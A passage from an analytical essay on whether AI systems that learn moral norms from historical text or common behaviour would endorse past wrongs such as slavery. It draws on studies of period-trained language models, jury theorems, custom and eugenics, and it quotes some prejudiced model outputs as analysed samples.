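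According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, talkie's developers took their question-and-answer pairs from old reference works, including etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals and encyclopedias. An etiquette manual lists injunctive norms and is written to improve its readers' behaviour, so this stage pushes the model towards what respectable writers approved of. The developers then used reinforcement learning, with another language model judging the answers. If the judge was a modern model, its preferences could have influenced talkie's answers without adding any modern facts.

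### Twelve verdicts from talkie

Talkie is a language model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of English published before 1931. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) collected its moral judgments for a game in which people guess how a model trained on text from another era will judge something.

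They took their subjects from opinion surveys. One pool held about 420 candidate questions, most of them questions that Gallup first asked between 1935 and 1969. Another held 44 from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey whose relevant questions begin in 1972. The researchers dropped questions that asked about facts or predictions, and those that would have made no sense to a reader in 1930. This left 41, from which they chose eight Gallup questions and four from the General Social Survey. The twelve cover:

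- married women's paid work and women in high political office
- contraception, abortion and premarital sex
- same-sex relations and the employment of an openly homosexual teacher
- interracial marriage
- the death penalty, euthanasia, the physical punishment of children and police permits for buying guns

Yakura and colleagues rewrote each question as an unfinished sentence without moral words, so that any approval or disapproval had to come from the model. In 1936, for example, Gallup asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. The new version described such a woman taking a paying job and stopped before the judgement. Some sentences needed several attempts. Talkie completed "For a woman to end a pregnancy is" as though it were about childbirth, until the researchers added "deliberately".

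For each sentence, the researchers asked talkie for a one-word judgement and then, in a separate step, for a reason. They repeated this 25 times, sampling so that each answer came up about as often as the model's probabilities implied. The result is a frequency like k / n in the threshold rule. They then chose one completion to represent the model, giving priority to the side that came up most often.

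Twenty-five completions are enough to identify a model's usual verdict when it nearly always gives the same one, but not when its completions are split. If 60% of them would favour one side in the long run, there is about a 15% chance that most of the 25 will favour the other. Talkie's completions were split on two subjects, euthanasia and the physical punishment of children, so its representative answers on those could easily have favoured the other side.

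Its answer about interracial marriage is the most relevant to legal discrimination, because many American states had bans on such marriages in 1930. Talkie's representative answer completed "Marriage between a man and woman of different races is" with "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage." This predicts that such marriages will go badly, but doesn't mention whether the law should forbid them. Someone in 1930 could have used the sentence to defend the bans, or could have believed it and still thought that the couple should be free to marry. It is good evidence that talkie reproduces the prejudice behind the bans, but weaker evidence that it would have endorsed the bans themselves.

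A question on segregation would have tested the endorsement claim more directly. Yakura and colleagues considered a 1954 Gallup question about that year's Supreme Court decision on school segregation, but it is not among the twelve they used. A model trained on pre-1931 text cannot know about the decision, so they explain how to recast the question as a sentence about teaching children of different races in the same schools.

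### How far the twelve verdicts can be trusted

Yakura and colleagues gave the same twelve sentences to GPT-5.5, a chat model that OpenAI released in 2026, and it disagreed with the model trained on old text on ten of them. If both had answered at random, they would have disagreed that often only about 2% of the time. But to choose the subjects, the researchers ranked General Social Survey questions by how far opinion had moved between the earliest and latest surveys, and they describe the final set as a sample of contested positions. A list that included perjury and cruelty to children would probably have produced far more agreement, so ten in twelve does not measure how much morality in general has changed since 1930.

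In 94 of its 300 initial answers, GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of taking a position, for instance by treating the matter as disputed, so the researchers then allowed it to answer only for or against. Some of the disagreements are therefore between a verdict that talkie gave freely and one that GPT-5.5 was forced to give.

An answer from talkie that differs from GPT-5.5's is not necessarily wrong. Talkie's answer on the death penalty was that it is justifiable for murder because no punishment could be too severe for so dreadful a crime, and many people today agree. The endorsement claim concerns practices now judged wrong. Of the twelve subjects, interracial marriage, women's work and women in office are much more relevant to that claim than euthanasia or gun permits, on which people remain divided.

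To see whether talkie's opinions resembled those of real people, Yakura and colleagues compared its verdicts with the earliest available survey results. It took the majority's side on five of the eight Gallup subjects. If abortion is left out, because the 1962 survey asked about a specific case and the sentence given to talkie was general, the score is five of seven. Neither figure is impressive:

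P(at least 5 of 8 by chance) = (56 + 28 + 8 + 1) / 256 = 36%

P(at least 5 of 7 by chance) = (21 + 7 + 1) / 128 = 23%

Flipping a coin would do as well in roughly a third of attempts at the first comparison and a quarter at the second. The surveys come from a later period than the one talkie represents, so these results don't show that it misrepresents its own. Gallup's polls began in 1935, and some of the questions date from the 1960s. Even a perfect model of opinion in 1930 would fail to match a 1960s majority wherever majority opinion had changed. Yakura and colleagues therefore treat the agreement as evidence about the model's voice, not as a test against the opinion of its own era.

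Talkie also probably does not represent 1930 in particular. The historian Benjamin Breen, in the essay *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, asked it 100 times what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. When asked about the American president, it sometimes named Herbert Hoover, who held office in 1930, and sometimes James Buchanan, with Abraham Lincoln expected to succeed him. A cutoff sets only the latest date of the text a model learns from, and the model combines that text with everything earlier in its training data. Talkie's view of interracial marriage may owe as much to writers from the 1850s as to those from the 1920s. In terms of the threshold rule, its reference class spans several generations and includes every English-language writer whose work its developers could collect.

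Yakura and colleagues are inconsistent about which version of talkie they used. One appendix describes the historical model as having no instruction tuning, but another identifies the instruction-tuned version as the one in the experiment. If the verdicts came from the tuned version, the etiquette manuals and the automated judge may have influenced them, whereas verdicts from the base version would reflect the old text more directly.

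Talkie's developers also trained a modern twin on recent web text, with the same design and the same amount of computation. This twin is a better comparison for talkie than GPT-5.5. Testing it on the twelve sentences would remove differences in size and reduce differences in training, so the training text would be the main explanation for any disagreement between the two models. Yakura and colleagues recommend this comparison for later work.

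### Prejudice in freely written text

A historical model can also express its period's attitudes without being asked for a judgement. Kocur trained three Polish models and gave the two larger ones, with 107 million and 349 million parameters, the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia". Both continued it as a newspaper column. The 107-million-parameter model produced the antisemitic stereotype of the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for office in the community. The larger model wrote in the style of a population study and invented its statistics, giving 700,000 foreign Jews and, three lines later, 82,000 in the whole province.

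That phrase names the subject and invites the hostility, so Kocur also used neutral openings from documents that mentioned no group. Of 2,577 continuations by the largest model, 320, or 12.4%, referred to a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of the 320 and judged three to be prejudiced. Scaling up from that sample gives:

(3 / 32) × (320 / 2,577) = 1.2% of all continuations

With only three cases, the true rate could be several times higher or lower. Automated judging did not help. Five current language models classified a similar set of continuations, and the highest resulting rate of prejudice was 6.3 times the lowest.

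The rate, near 1%, measures only how often the subject comes up with hostility. The reply to "The Jewish question in Galicia" is more relevant to the endorsement claim, which concerns what the model would answer if someone raised the subject. That reply is still only a continuation in the style of a newspaper. It gives no verdict on any law or practice, although a reader who took it as advice would be unlikely to conclude that Jews deserved equal treatment.

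Göttlich and colleagues built the Ranke-4B models, which have 4 billion parameters and were trained on text with cutoffs ranging from 1913 to 1946. They write that models trained this way reproduce the beliefs and moral judgements of their period more reliably than modern models prompted to imitate it. Their published samples from the 1913 version include answers about women and homosexual men, and they warn that the models will repeat the racism, antisemitism and misogyny of their sources. They regard this as useful for studying how people came to accept such views. Individual samples show that a model can produce an attitude, but measuring how often it does so requires repeated sampling, as in the talkie study.

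### Slavery needs an earlier cutoff

Parliament passed the act abolishing slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, and the United States abolished slavery in 1865. A model with a 1913 cutoff has learned from almost half a century of American writing published after abolition. If it condemned slavery, a model with an 1860 cutoff might still not have done so, because the later model might have learned the condemnation entirely from authors who wrote after abolition. A defence of slavery from the 1913 model would be stronger evidence for the endorsement claim, since the model would have defended the practice despite training on decades of contrary text.

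Most of the known models have this problem:

| Model | Source of the text | Cutoff | Parameters in the largest version | Cutoff compared with American abolition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | English-language print | 1930 | 13 billion | 65 years after |
| Wieszcz-XIX | Polish print | 1918 | 349 million | 53 years after |
| TypewriterLM | English-language print | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 48 years after |
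| Ranke-4B, earliest version | Mostly English, with other European languages | 1913 | 4 billion | 48 years after |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | London print | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 10 years after |

Talkie's tendency to answer as though the year were 1860 does not solve the problem. A researcher could ask about slavery only in conversations where Talkie has named Buchanan as president, but those answers would still come from parameters trained on text up to 1930.

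Some models have earlier cutoffs. A hobby project, *building llm from scratch part1* (2025), trained two models, of 117 and 354 million parameters, on more than 218 London sources from 1500 to 1850. That cutoff is 15 years before American abolition but 17 years after Parliament's act, and Londoners of 1850 had little reason to defend slavery after their own country had given it up. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a Classical Chinese model with a cutoff before the 1860s, when Chinese law still allowed slavery. It is intended for research on historical language and on knowledge cutoffs. It might be a better test than the London models, because Western abolitionists had much less influence on Chinese writers of that period.

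A test of attitudes to American slavery would need American text from before 1861, and preferably a separate model for the South. As with talkie, a researcher could write an unfinished sentence such as "For a planter to buy a field hand at auction is", draw a few hundred completions and count how many express approval. The main obstacle is the amount of text. Kocur's 349-million-parameter model needed 6.7 billion tokens and still made mistakes, such as having a servant enter a room before knocking. The 107-million-parameter model wrote a scene that became incoherent within four lines. A Southern model of similar size might produce a one-word verdict but give reasons too muddled to confirm what the verdict meant.

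The builder's treatment of reprints could also decide the verdict. Kocur removed near-identical copies of documents. The Ranke team kept them, reasoning that a text which turns up in several collections had probably reached more readers. Suppose that a Southern corpus contains 30 defences of slavery, each surviving in one copy, and ten attacks on it, each surviving in six copies, all of about the same length:

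without duplicates: 30 / (30 + 10) = 75% of the text defends slavery

with duplicates: 30 / (30 + 60) = 33% of the text defends slavery

If the model's completions follow these shares, the first version produces text approving of slavery and the second produces text condemning it. Both ways of preparing the training text are reasonable, and neither builder would have intended to settle a moral question.

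### Printed opinion and actual conduct

Even a well-built model trained on Southern text would test a learner that reads what people wrote, whereas the census counts tested one that observes what people did. The two can easily disagree. With a threshold of one half, the learner in the census test would forbid owning slaves, because fewer than half of families owned them. But Southern newspapers and sermons were full of defences of slavery, and a model trained on those might approve of it.

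Printed text represents people in proportion to how much they published. In the imagined Northern town with 40 public defenders of slavery and 60 public critics, a language model leaves out the silent majority, even though nobody chose to ignore them. If the defenders own the local newspaper and write ten articles each while the critics write two each, 77% of the articles (400 of 520) defend slavery, although the critics outnumber the defenders.

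Enslaved people had the strongest objections to slavery and the least access to print. Several Southern states made it a crime to teach them to read or write, and the narratives that some published after escaping appeared mostly in the North and in Britain. Training a model only on Southern print would leave out nearly all of these narratives. Yakura and colleagues point out that preserving, digitising and selecting texts for training adds further distortions. About four-fifths of Kocur's Polish text came from a single digitising institution, so what that institution tends to collect affects what the models treat as typical.

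Yet print also preserves dissent that people's behaviour doesn't show, as the leaflets for the Montgomery boycott did. Print may be most useful in this way for everyday acts that most people never think to defend. In the 1850s few people wrote about whether it was acceptable to buy a cotton shirt, and many of those who did were abolitionists urging a boycott of slave-grown goods. A model trained on that writing could therefore complete a sentence about buying slave-grown cotton mainly from what critics wrote, and so produce a condemnation of something nearly everybody did.

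Asking a model to complete unfinished moral sentences generally favours subjects that people argued about. An auction notice that treats the sale of a person as routine may be better evidence of what the town accepted, but it contains no phrase like "is wrong, because", so it has little effect on how the model completes such a sentence. A researcher could reduce this bias by also asking the model to continue ordinary scenes, as Kocur did, and recording whether the narrator treats the sale as remarkable.

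The wording of the question can change whose opinion the model gives. *Chronologic* (2026) tests whether models can answer as a writer in a stated historical setting would, such as "an Indian historian in the 1920s". A user could similarly ask a model trained on pre-war American text to answer as a Charleston cotton merchant or a Boston minister, and the reference class would then depend on the user as well as the builder. *Chronologic* also raises the possibility that training smooths away differences between the documents, which would make the merchant and the minister more alike than their real counterparts were. Its evaluation is partly meant to assess how far this could mislead a casual user who asks what "Victorians thought about" a social problem and gets a single confident answer, even though Victorians disagreed about it.

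## When common practice is evidence that an act is acceptable

A frequency learner would give a traveller good advice about how to greet a stranger, where to queue and what to call a judge. Commonness can be good evidence that an act is acceptable, for at least three reasons. Many rules exist only because people follow them, old customs can hold knowledge that nobody can state, and many people judging independently can make fewer mistakes than one person. None of these reasons justifies treating slavery as acceptable because it was common.

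### Rules that hold because people follow them

When two strangers meet, it hardly matters whether they shake hands or bow, but it is awkward if they do different things. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) uses greetings as an example of a convention, where people benefit from doing what their peers do and several options would serve equally well. Suppose that a share q of a town shakes hands and the rest bow. A newcomer's chance of matching the next stranger is:

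if the newcomer shakes hands: q

if the newcomer bows: 1 − q

Shaking hands is the better choice whenever q is above 0.5, so the threshold of one half, which was arbitrary for slaveholding, is correct here. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) describes conventions as behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. If drivers remembered everyone keeping to the other side of the road, they would keep to that side too.

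Moral rules seem to work differently, and even young children notice. In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues began asking children whether misbehaviour such as hitting a classmate or wearing pyjamas to school would still be wrong if the teacher had no rule against it, or if it happened at another school or in another country. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, most children distinguish the two kinds of act by their fourth birthday. They say that hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it, usually because it hurts someone, but that wearing pyjamas is wrong only where a rule forbids it. On Turiel's account, moral rules concern harm, injustice and rights, while conventions help people coordinate.

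The philosophy article *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* distinguishes moral from conventional judgements by the role that social practices play in grounding them. Common practice is part of the reason to shake hands, but not part of the reason to avoid hitting people. Counting how many people follow a convention therefore measures part of the reason to follow it.

Buying a person does not fit any of these descriptions of a convention. The person being sold gains nothing from the bidders all behaving alike, never agreed to the practice, and would suffer just as much if everyone else in town thought the sale acceptable. A convention does not normally make it acceptable to severely harm people who never accepted it. Custom could at most settle how to run the auction, such as whether bidders raise a hand or call out.

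Adults do not apply Turiel's distinction as cleanly as children do in the playground cases. *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) reports an online survey of 1,635 people about more serious harms. Of those asked about slavery, 11% said it was OK in ancient Greece and Rome, and 7% said it was OK in the American South. Many accepted an officer whipping a drunken sailor 300 years ago but not in 2004. When the Pentagon had not prohibited physical abuse of elite military trainees, 58% of respondents said the abuse was OK, compared with 9% when it had. The whipping story changed the date, the law and how common whipping was all at once, so the result does not show that commonness made the difference. But people evidently excuse some harms because of their setting, and a system trained on their judgments would learn to do the same.

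The learner also has no easy way to tell which rules are conventions. Nearly everyone in the town keeps to the same side of the road and nearly everyone refrains from murder, so the share of people following each rule is close to 1. Conventions tend to vary from place to place, but slavery did too, so a learner that relied on local variation to identify conventions would misclassify slavery as one. In 1860 slavery was legal in 15 of the 33 states, and Senator Stephen Douglas of Illinois argued that the settlers of each territory should decide whether to allow it.

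Asking the townspeople which of their rules are mere custom might not help either. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) proposes that people come to see their most deeply ingrained moral norms as unconditional. If so, white residents could feel as strongly that Black residents must step off the pavement for them as they do that theft is wrong.

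### Customs that nobody can explain

The politician Edmund Burke made the best-known case for trusting custom in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He thought that each person's "private stock of reason" was small, and that people would do better to draw on the reason nations had accumulated over the ages. On this view, a practice that has lasted for centuries has survived more circumstances than any reformer can imagine.

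In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, so no planner can collect it. He later extended the idea to rules of conduct, arguing that groups discover rules by chance, groups with useful rules grow and attract imitators, and people end up following rules whose purpose they cannot explain.

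Cassava is the standard example. Bitter varieties of this starchy root release cyanide when people eat them. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reproduces the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account from *The Secret of Our Success*. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, fibre and starch. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. This work takes about a quarter of their day. Boiling alone would remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness, so a woman who only boiled the roots would think it had worked. Years later her family would develop goitre, paralysis of the legs or other signs of chronic poisoning, and she would be unlikely to trace them to the cassava.

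*How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) gives a similar case involving maize. Traditional recipes in the Americas add wood ash to the meal, which releases niacin and so prevents the disease pellagra. People told interviewers that the ash was just their custom and not necessary. A frequency learner would have kept the ash, while a system that required a reason for each step might have dropped it.

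Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the Tukanoans are acting on faith. The laborious early steps have benefits that anyone can notice. Darna Dufour, whose measurements Henrich relied on, told them that the final wait improves the bread's taste and texture. Mercier and Morin accept that the Tukanoans may have acquired this taste from the custom itself. The dispute makes little difference to the defence of frequency learning, because in either case the common method removes a residue of poison that the cooks do not know about.

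More seriously, the knowledge in a custom comes from its long history, but a frequency learner counts only how many people in its data follow the custom. In Kahemba, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the recommended method is to soak bitter cassava for three or four nights and then dry it in the sun. *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment* reports that shortcuts become common during droughts or when the cassava trade is busy, and that signs of poisoning follow. In certain villages, up to 20% of people reportedly have konzo, a disease that paralyses the legs. A learner using recent data could approve the shortcuts during the months when they were making people ill. A custom may also fail to prevent harms that are hard to see. According to *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide*, cyanide exposure too low to cause konzo can still impair children's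 development.

When a family skips steps in preparing cassava, that same family falls ill, so the safer method has an advantage over the generations. Slavery had no such correction, because enslaved people suffered the harm while the people who decided whether to continue it gained. Henrich holds that people learn from those who seem successful and prestigious, and in the cotton states these were often planters. Copying could therefore have spread slaveholding just as it spreads safe ways of preparing cassava.

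Maddamsetti and Bower-Bir (2018), in *Parallels and promising directions*, make the same point about norms in general. People may teach a norm because it benefits them, some norms unduly burden part of the community, and a community may settle on one arrangement over another for no particular reason. Henrich concedes that cultural learning can produce "all manner of maladaptive practices". Burke did not think slavery's long history justified it, either. Around 1780 he drafted a code to restrain the slave trade and prepare for gradual emancipation.

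### A jury of 101

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem that gives a different reason to count heads. Take a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Every judge has the same probability p of being right, and the judges' errors are independent. If p is above one half, a majority of a larger (odd-numbered) group is more likely to be right than a majority of a smaller one, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. If p is below one half, the majority becomes less reliable as the group grows. With 101 judges, the majority is right when at least 51 of them are:

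P(majority right) = Σ C(101, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to k = 101

- With p at 60%, the majority is right about 98% of the time.
- With p at 40%, it is right about 2% of the time.

To apply the theorem to the estate sale, we treat each of the 20 people with money as a judge who bids only if he thinks that buying a person is acceptable. Fourteen bid and six do not. If each is right 60% of the time, and the odds start out even, the bids raise the odds that buying is acceptable to (0.6/0.4)¹⁴⁻⁶, or about 26 to 1. If each is right only 40% of the time, the same bids make the odds about 26 to 1 that buying is wrong, and we can't tell from the count which accuracy is correct.

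Independence is just as hard to secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that even judges who never influence one another tend to make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts and circumstances. Suppose that these shared influences are helpful in 80% of cases, where each judge is right 60% of the time, and misleading in the other 20%, where accuracy falls to 40%. Then:

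P(majority of 101 right) = 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 79%

Adding a million more judges would raise this only to 80%, because the influences the judges share limit how accurate the group can be. Free Southerners read many of the same newspapers, heard similar sermons and depended on the same crop. They also shared an interest in keeping slavery, so asking another thousand of them would have added little evidence.

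The jury argument also conflicts with the argument from custom. Henrich's cooks are safe because they copy their elders without judging each step, but Condorcet's judges add information only if they do not copy. If 100 people copy one judge who is right 60% of the time, the verdict of all 101 is still right only 60% of the time. The theorem also does not apply to greetings, because it requires a correct answer that does not depend on how people vote, and the correct greeting is whichever one most people use.

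Slavery's jury also left out the people who knew most about it. A jury of 101 that reflected the whole population of South Carolina in 1860 would have had about 58 enslaved members and 43 free ones. Suppose that a free juror is right about slavery 40% of the time and an enslaved juror 95% of the time. The expected number of correct votes is:

43 × 0.40 + 58 × 0.95 = 72 out of 101

If the errors are independent, this jury is almost certain to condemn slavery, whereas 101 of the free jurors would do so about 2% of the time. The accuracy figures are invented, and enslaved jurors had an interest in the outcome too. People harmed by a practice are not always right to object to it. A burglar's objection to prison, for example, doesn't show that imprisoning him is wrong. But enslaved people had direct evidence of the harm slavery did, and free jurors had a motive to overlook it, so leaving out the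 enslaved biases the verdict towards slavery.

### Eugenics and the case for caution

Eugenics, the attempt to improve human heredity by controlling who has children, seems to show the advantage of sticking to what ordinary people do, because educated reformers promoted it. Its American supporters included the Yale economist Irving Fisher and David Starr Jordan, Stanford's first president. In Britain, John Maynard Keynes was a director of the Eugenics Society. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one in 1927. More than 30 states eventually passed such laws, under which surgeons sterilised at least 60,000 people.

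A learner that inferred norms from how people commonly behaved in 1907 would have forbidden sterilising people against their will, because almost nobody did it. Some evidence suggests that the public was also more cautious than its legislators. When Oregon's legislature passed a sterilisation law in 1913, opponents forced a referendum, and about 56% of voters rejected the law. The legislature passed another in 1917.

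Later evidence shows public support for eugenics. Families entered eugenic contests at state fairs from 1920, and in a 1937 poll for *Fortune* magazine about two-thirds of Americans favoured sterilising "mental defectives". A learner trained on public opinion that year would have endorsed the policy. A learner that counted only the conduct of the heads of California's state hospitals might have endorsed it too, since California carried out about a third of the country's sterilisations. Some of the firmest opposition came from the Catholic Church, which objected on grounds of doctrine and not because sterilisation was unusual.

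In 1907, a learner that judged acts by how common they were would have rightly rejected compulsory sterilisation, but for the poor reason that it was rare. In the South of 1860, it would have rejected freeing slaves for the same reason. Compulsory sterilisation did severe and permanent harm to people who had not agreed to it, while emancipation ended such a harm, so a rule against new harms of that kind would have blocked Indiana's sterilisation law without blocking emancipation. But to apply that rule, the learner must be able to recognise harm, which it cannot learn from how common an act is. The history of eugenics is a reason to be wary of drastic new interventions, but it does not show that familiar ones are safe.

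### When to trust a count

Frequency is good evidence when the stakes are low, people choose independently, and the count includes those who bear the costs. How low the stakes must be depends on the reliability of the count. Let p be the probability, given the count, that an act is acceptable. Let B be the loss if the learner forbids an acceptable act, and H the harm if it permits an unacceptable one. Permitting the act is the better bet when:

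p × B > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently H / B < p / (1 − p)

If p is 98%, the right-hand side is 49. Permitting a wrong greeting causes a moment's embarrassment, which is about as bad as forbidding a good one, so the count is easily reliable enough to justify permitting the greeting. Permitting the sale of a person can deprive that person of freedom for life, while forbidding it only prevents the bidder from making a purchase. The harm is far more than 49 times the loss, so the learner should forbid the sale even if Condorcet's ideal jury has approved it.

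The same reasoning applies when the learner would forbid something because it is rare. Few Northerners hid fugitives, but a ban on hiding them would have harmed the fugitives far more than it protected anyone else. Cassava is an unusual case because the stakes are high and the cooks copy one another, yet the common way of preparing it is still worth following. The evidence for it comes from generations of families who experienced the effects of their own cooking, and the number of people who use it today adds little to that evidence.

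A queue makes the same demand of everyone, and a person who waits today benefits when others wait tomorrow. The seating rule on Montgomery's buses could also pass for a convention, but it required only Black passengers to give up their seats. Because they obeyed under threat of arrest, counting them among the people who followed the rule would not show what they would have chosen freely.

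## The argument that learning from common behaviour stops moral progress

A frequency learner that mistook Montgomery's seating rule for a convention would have given bad advice, but bad advice does not by itself keep a rule in place. The freezing claim, that using such a learner delays or prevents the correction of wrong practices, takes a longer argument:

1. The system's verdicts follow prevailing norms.
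2. Some prevailing norms are seriously wrong.
3. Past corrections of such norms began with minorities who departed from common practice.
4. Widespread use of the system weakens such minorities.
5. So the system delays or prevents the correction of norms that are wrong today.

The conclusion follows only if future corrections resemble past ones and nothing makes up for what the minorities lose. It also matters whether the learner delays a correction or prevents it. Suppose a successful campaign against some practice has a 2% chance of beginning each year. The average wait is 50 years, and the chance that no such campaign has begun after a century is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. If the learner halves the yearly chance, the average wait doubles to 100 years, and the chance of none after a century rises to 37%. That delay would be terrible for the people the practice harms, but the campaign would still begin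 eventually. The learner would prevent the correction only if it removed almost all of the yearly chance, or if the opportunity for a campaign were brief.

### Calcified norms

The main statement of the argument is in Kenward and Sinclair's (2021) *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*. They discuss machines that compute with representations of moral values, either to act or to advise people. A self-driving car that has to hit either three adults or two children is such a machine, but a fire alarm is not.

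Someone has to choose a system's values, because universal principles such as human rights do not determine whether a car should protect its passenger or a pedestrian, or how a hospital should divide scarce treatment among patients with different diseases. Kenward and Sinclair expect companies to fill the gap with their users' values, because people trust a system more when it keeps making the decisions they expect. This is a reason to expect verdicts to follow prevailing norms even when a system's makers write every rule by hand. The same incentive would sometimes restore the prevailing norm when a count of behaviour narrowly goes against it. A learner with a threshold of one half would have forbidden slaveholding in Mississippi by a single percentage point, but a company selling the system to planters would soon have lowered the threshold to permit it.

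Kenward and Sinclair fear that machines will "calcify" values themselves, which differs from the more familiar worry about bias. When some systems for screening job applicants discriminated against women, this went against the values their users professed, so critics could appeal to those values. Kenward and Sinclair say it is enough for their argument that people sometimes listen to a machine when they might otherwise have listened to a progressive human voice. This condition is easy to meet, but meeting it would show only that the effect exists, not that it is large.

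Learning from common behaviour could stop moral progress most directly through moral outsourcing, in which people hand a moral decision to someone else. Even some non-religious Jews, for instance, ask a rabbi to decide medical dilemmas for them. People who rely heavily on automated systems can lose the ability and motivation to make decisions themselves, as some pilots have with autopilots, and Kenward and Sinclair expect the same to happen with moral decisions. People also tend to state more progressive values than they act on, and the mismatch makes them uncomfortable. A system that has learned from common behaviour could ease that discomfort by rating their behaviour as acceptable, which would give them less reason to change it.

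Moral machines could also become hard to change in the way that laws do. The legal scholar Simon Deakin describes "frozen accidents" in English employment law, rules written for masters and servants that remain in force although they suit modern employment badly. He argues that such rules persist because new legal frameworks rely on old ones, which makes the old ones hard to remove, and because people tend to justify whatever arrangement they already have. Kenward and Sinclair think that both reasons could apply to machine morality, since people expect reliable and definitive judgements from it as they do from the law. The comparison works best where other software comes to depend on a system's verdicts, as new statutes depend on old ones. But laws can also bring about moral change, as when Parliament passed a law ending the British slave trade after campaigners petitioned it from all over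 the country.

Someone who objects to a model's moral judgement may have nobody to appeal to. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that Delphi, a model trained on crowdworkers' moral judgements, recombines those judgements into new ones that the workers never made and cannot control. No particular person or company takes responsibility for Delphi's answers.

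Their main objection is to treating average judgement as a guide to ethics at all. A model like Delphi learns from pairs of a situation s and a judgement j, and its training probably minimises a quantity like this, summed over all the pairs:

−Σ log p(j | s)

Here p(j | s) is the probability that the model assigns to the judgement a worker made. If 70% of workers call an act acceptable, the sum is smallest when the model assigns "acceptable" a probability of 0.7. Even a perfectly trained model would therefore only reproduce the split of opinion among the workers in its data at the time they answered.

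Talat and colleagues contrast this with a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess came very close. The ox had a weight that anyone could check on a scale, but they hold that moral questions have no answer of that kind. People form their ethics through debate and dissent from accepted views, as they did over slavery and homosexuality. Averaging opinions at one moment leaves out the process that changes them. In some parts of Europe, for example, most people hold prejudiced views about Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could inherit those views. This objection goes further than the doubts about Condorcet's jury theorem, which were about whether the jurors were accurate and independent, not whether there was a right answer to find.

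Jiang and colleagues, who built Delphi, take no side on whether moral questions have right answers. If they do, the researchers suggest, averaging many judgements might approach them, as averaging many guesses approaches the number of marbles in a jar. If they don't, the judgements can still serve as raw material for constructing a morality. The researchers also reject the objection that conflicting judgements make a poor starting point, because moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and try to reconcile them. They concede that Delphi does not reconcile judgements in the way those philosophers require.

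Delphi's developers respond to the concern that it would reinforce the norms it describes mainly by comparing it to opinion surveys, where reporting a majority view does not mean endorsing it. They also say that they do not endorse using Delphi to make decisions, that they warn users the demonstration is for research, and that they support regulation against misuse. They accept that people might still treat such a system as a moral authority.

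The comparison with surveys overlooks that someone who reads that 70% of people approve of something can see that 30% do not, whereas Delphi's user sees only "it's okay". Telling people the share who approve can even encourage change. In Riyadh, men who learned how many of their neighbours approved of women working were more likely to sign their wives up for a job service. Talat and colleagues say that automating moral judgement closes off debate, but they do not measure this. Delphi's public demonstration, however, prompted debate, drawing more than four million queries and a good deal of criticism in the press.

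### Whether today's norms include a serious error

Almost everyone agrees that some past norms were seriously wrong, but the freezing claim matters now only if some of today's norms are wrong too. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argues that some probably are. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing that involves many members of society. People who never owned a slave but bought what slaves produced count as involved.

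Williams first argues by induction. Nearly every earlier society did terrible things that its members thought acceptable. The Romans congratulated themselves on giving up human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams's own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted, and he finds it hard to believe that his generation is the first to get everything right. He admits that he is not a historian and that his view of how sincere past wrongdoers were is largely an impression.

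His other argument needs no history. Suppose that someone is 95% confident that society is not making a catastrophic mistake about abortion, 95% confident that it is not making one about prisons, and equally confident about 13 other matters. If the 15 are independent:

P(no catastrophe) = 0.95¹⁵ = 46%

Suppose a person thinks that each of 15 possible catastrophic mistakes has a 5% chance of being real. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is about 46%, so the person should think it more likely than not that at least one is real. The figure depends on how the mistakes are related. If no two could occur together, it would be only 25% (1 − 15 × 0.05). If they all occurred together or not at all, it would be 95%. Williams considers 46% too generous, since a full list would have far more than 15 items and some of them exclude one another, such as punishing criminals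 too harshly and punishing them too leniently. Other mistakes probably go together, though, because a society with a wrong idea of what gives a being moral importance might be wrong about several kinds of being at once.

One of his examples is the slaughter of about a hundred million pigs a year in the United States. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a person, and killing is wrong in proportion to consciousness, this is as bad as killing a million people every year. Society could also be making mistakes in the opposite direction. If neither animals nor fetuses matter morally, it may be wronging the million or so American women a year who become pregnant by accident and raise the child, often severely disrupting their own plans, because their culture has taught them that they should.

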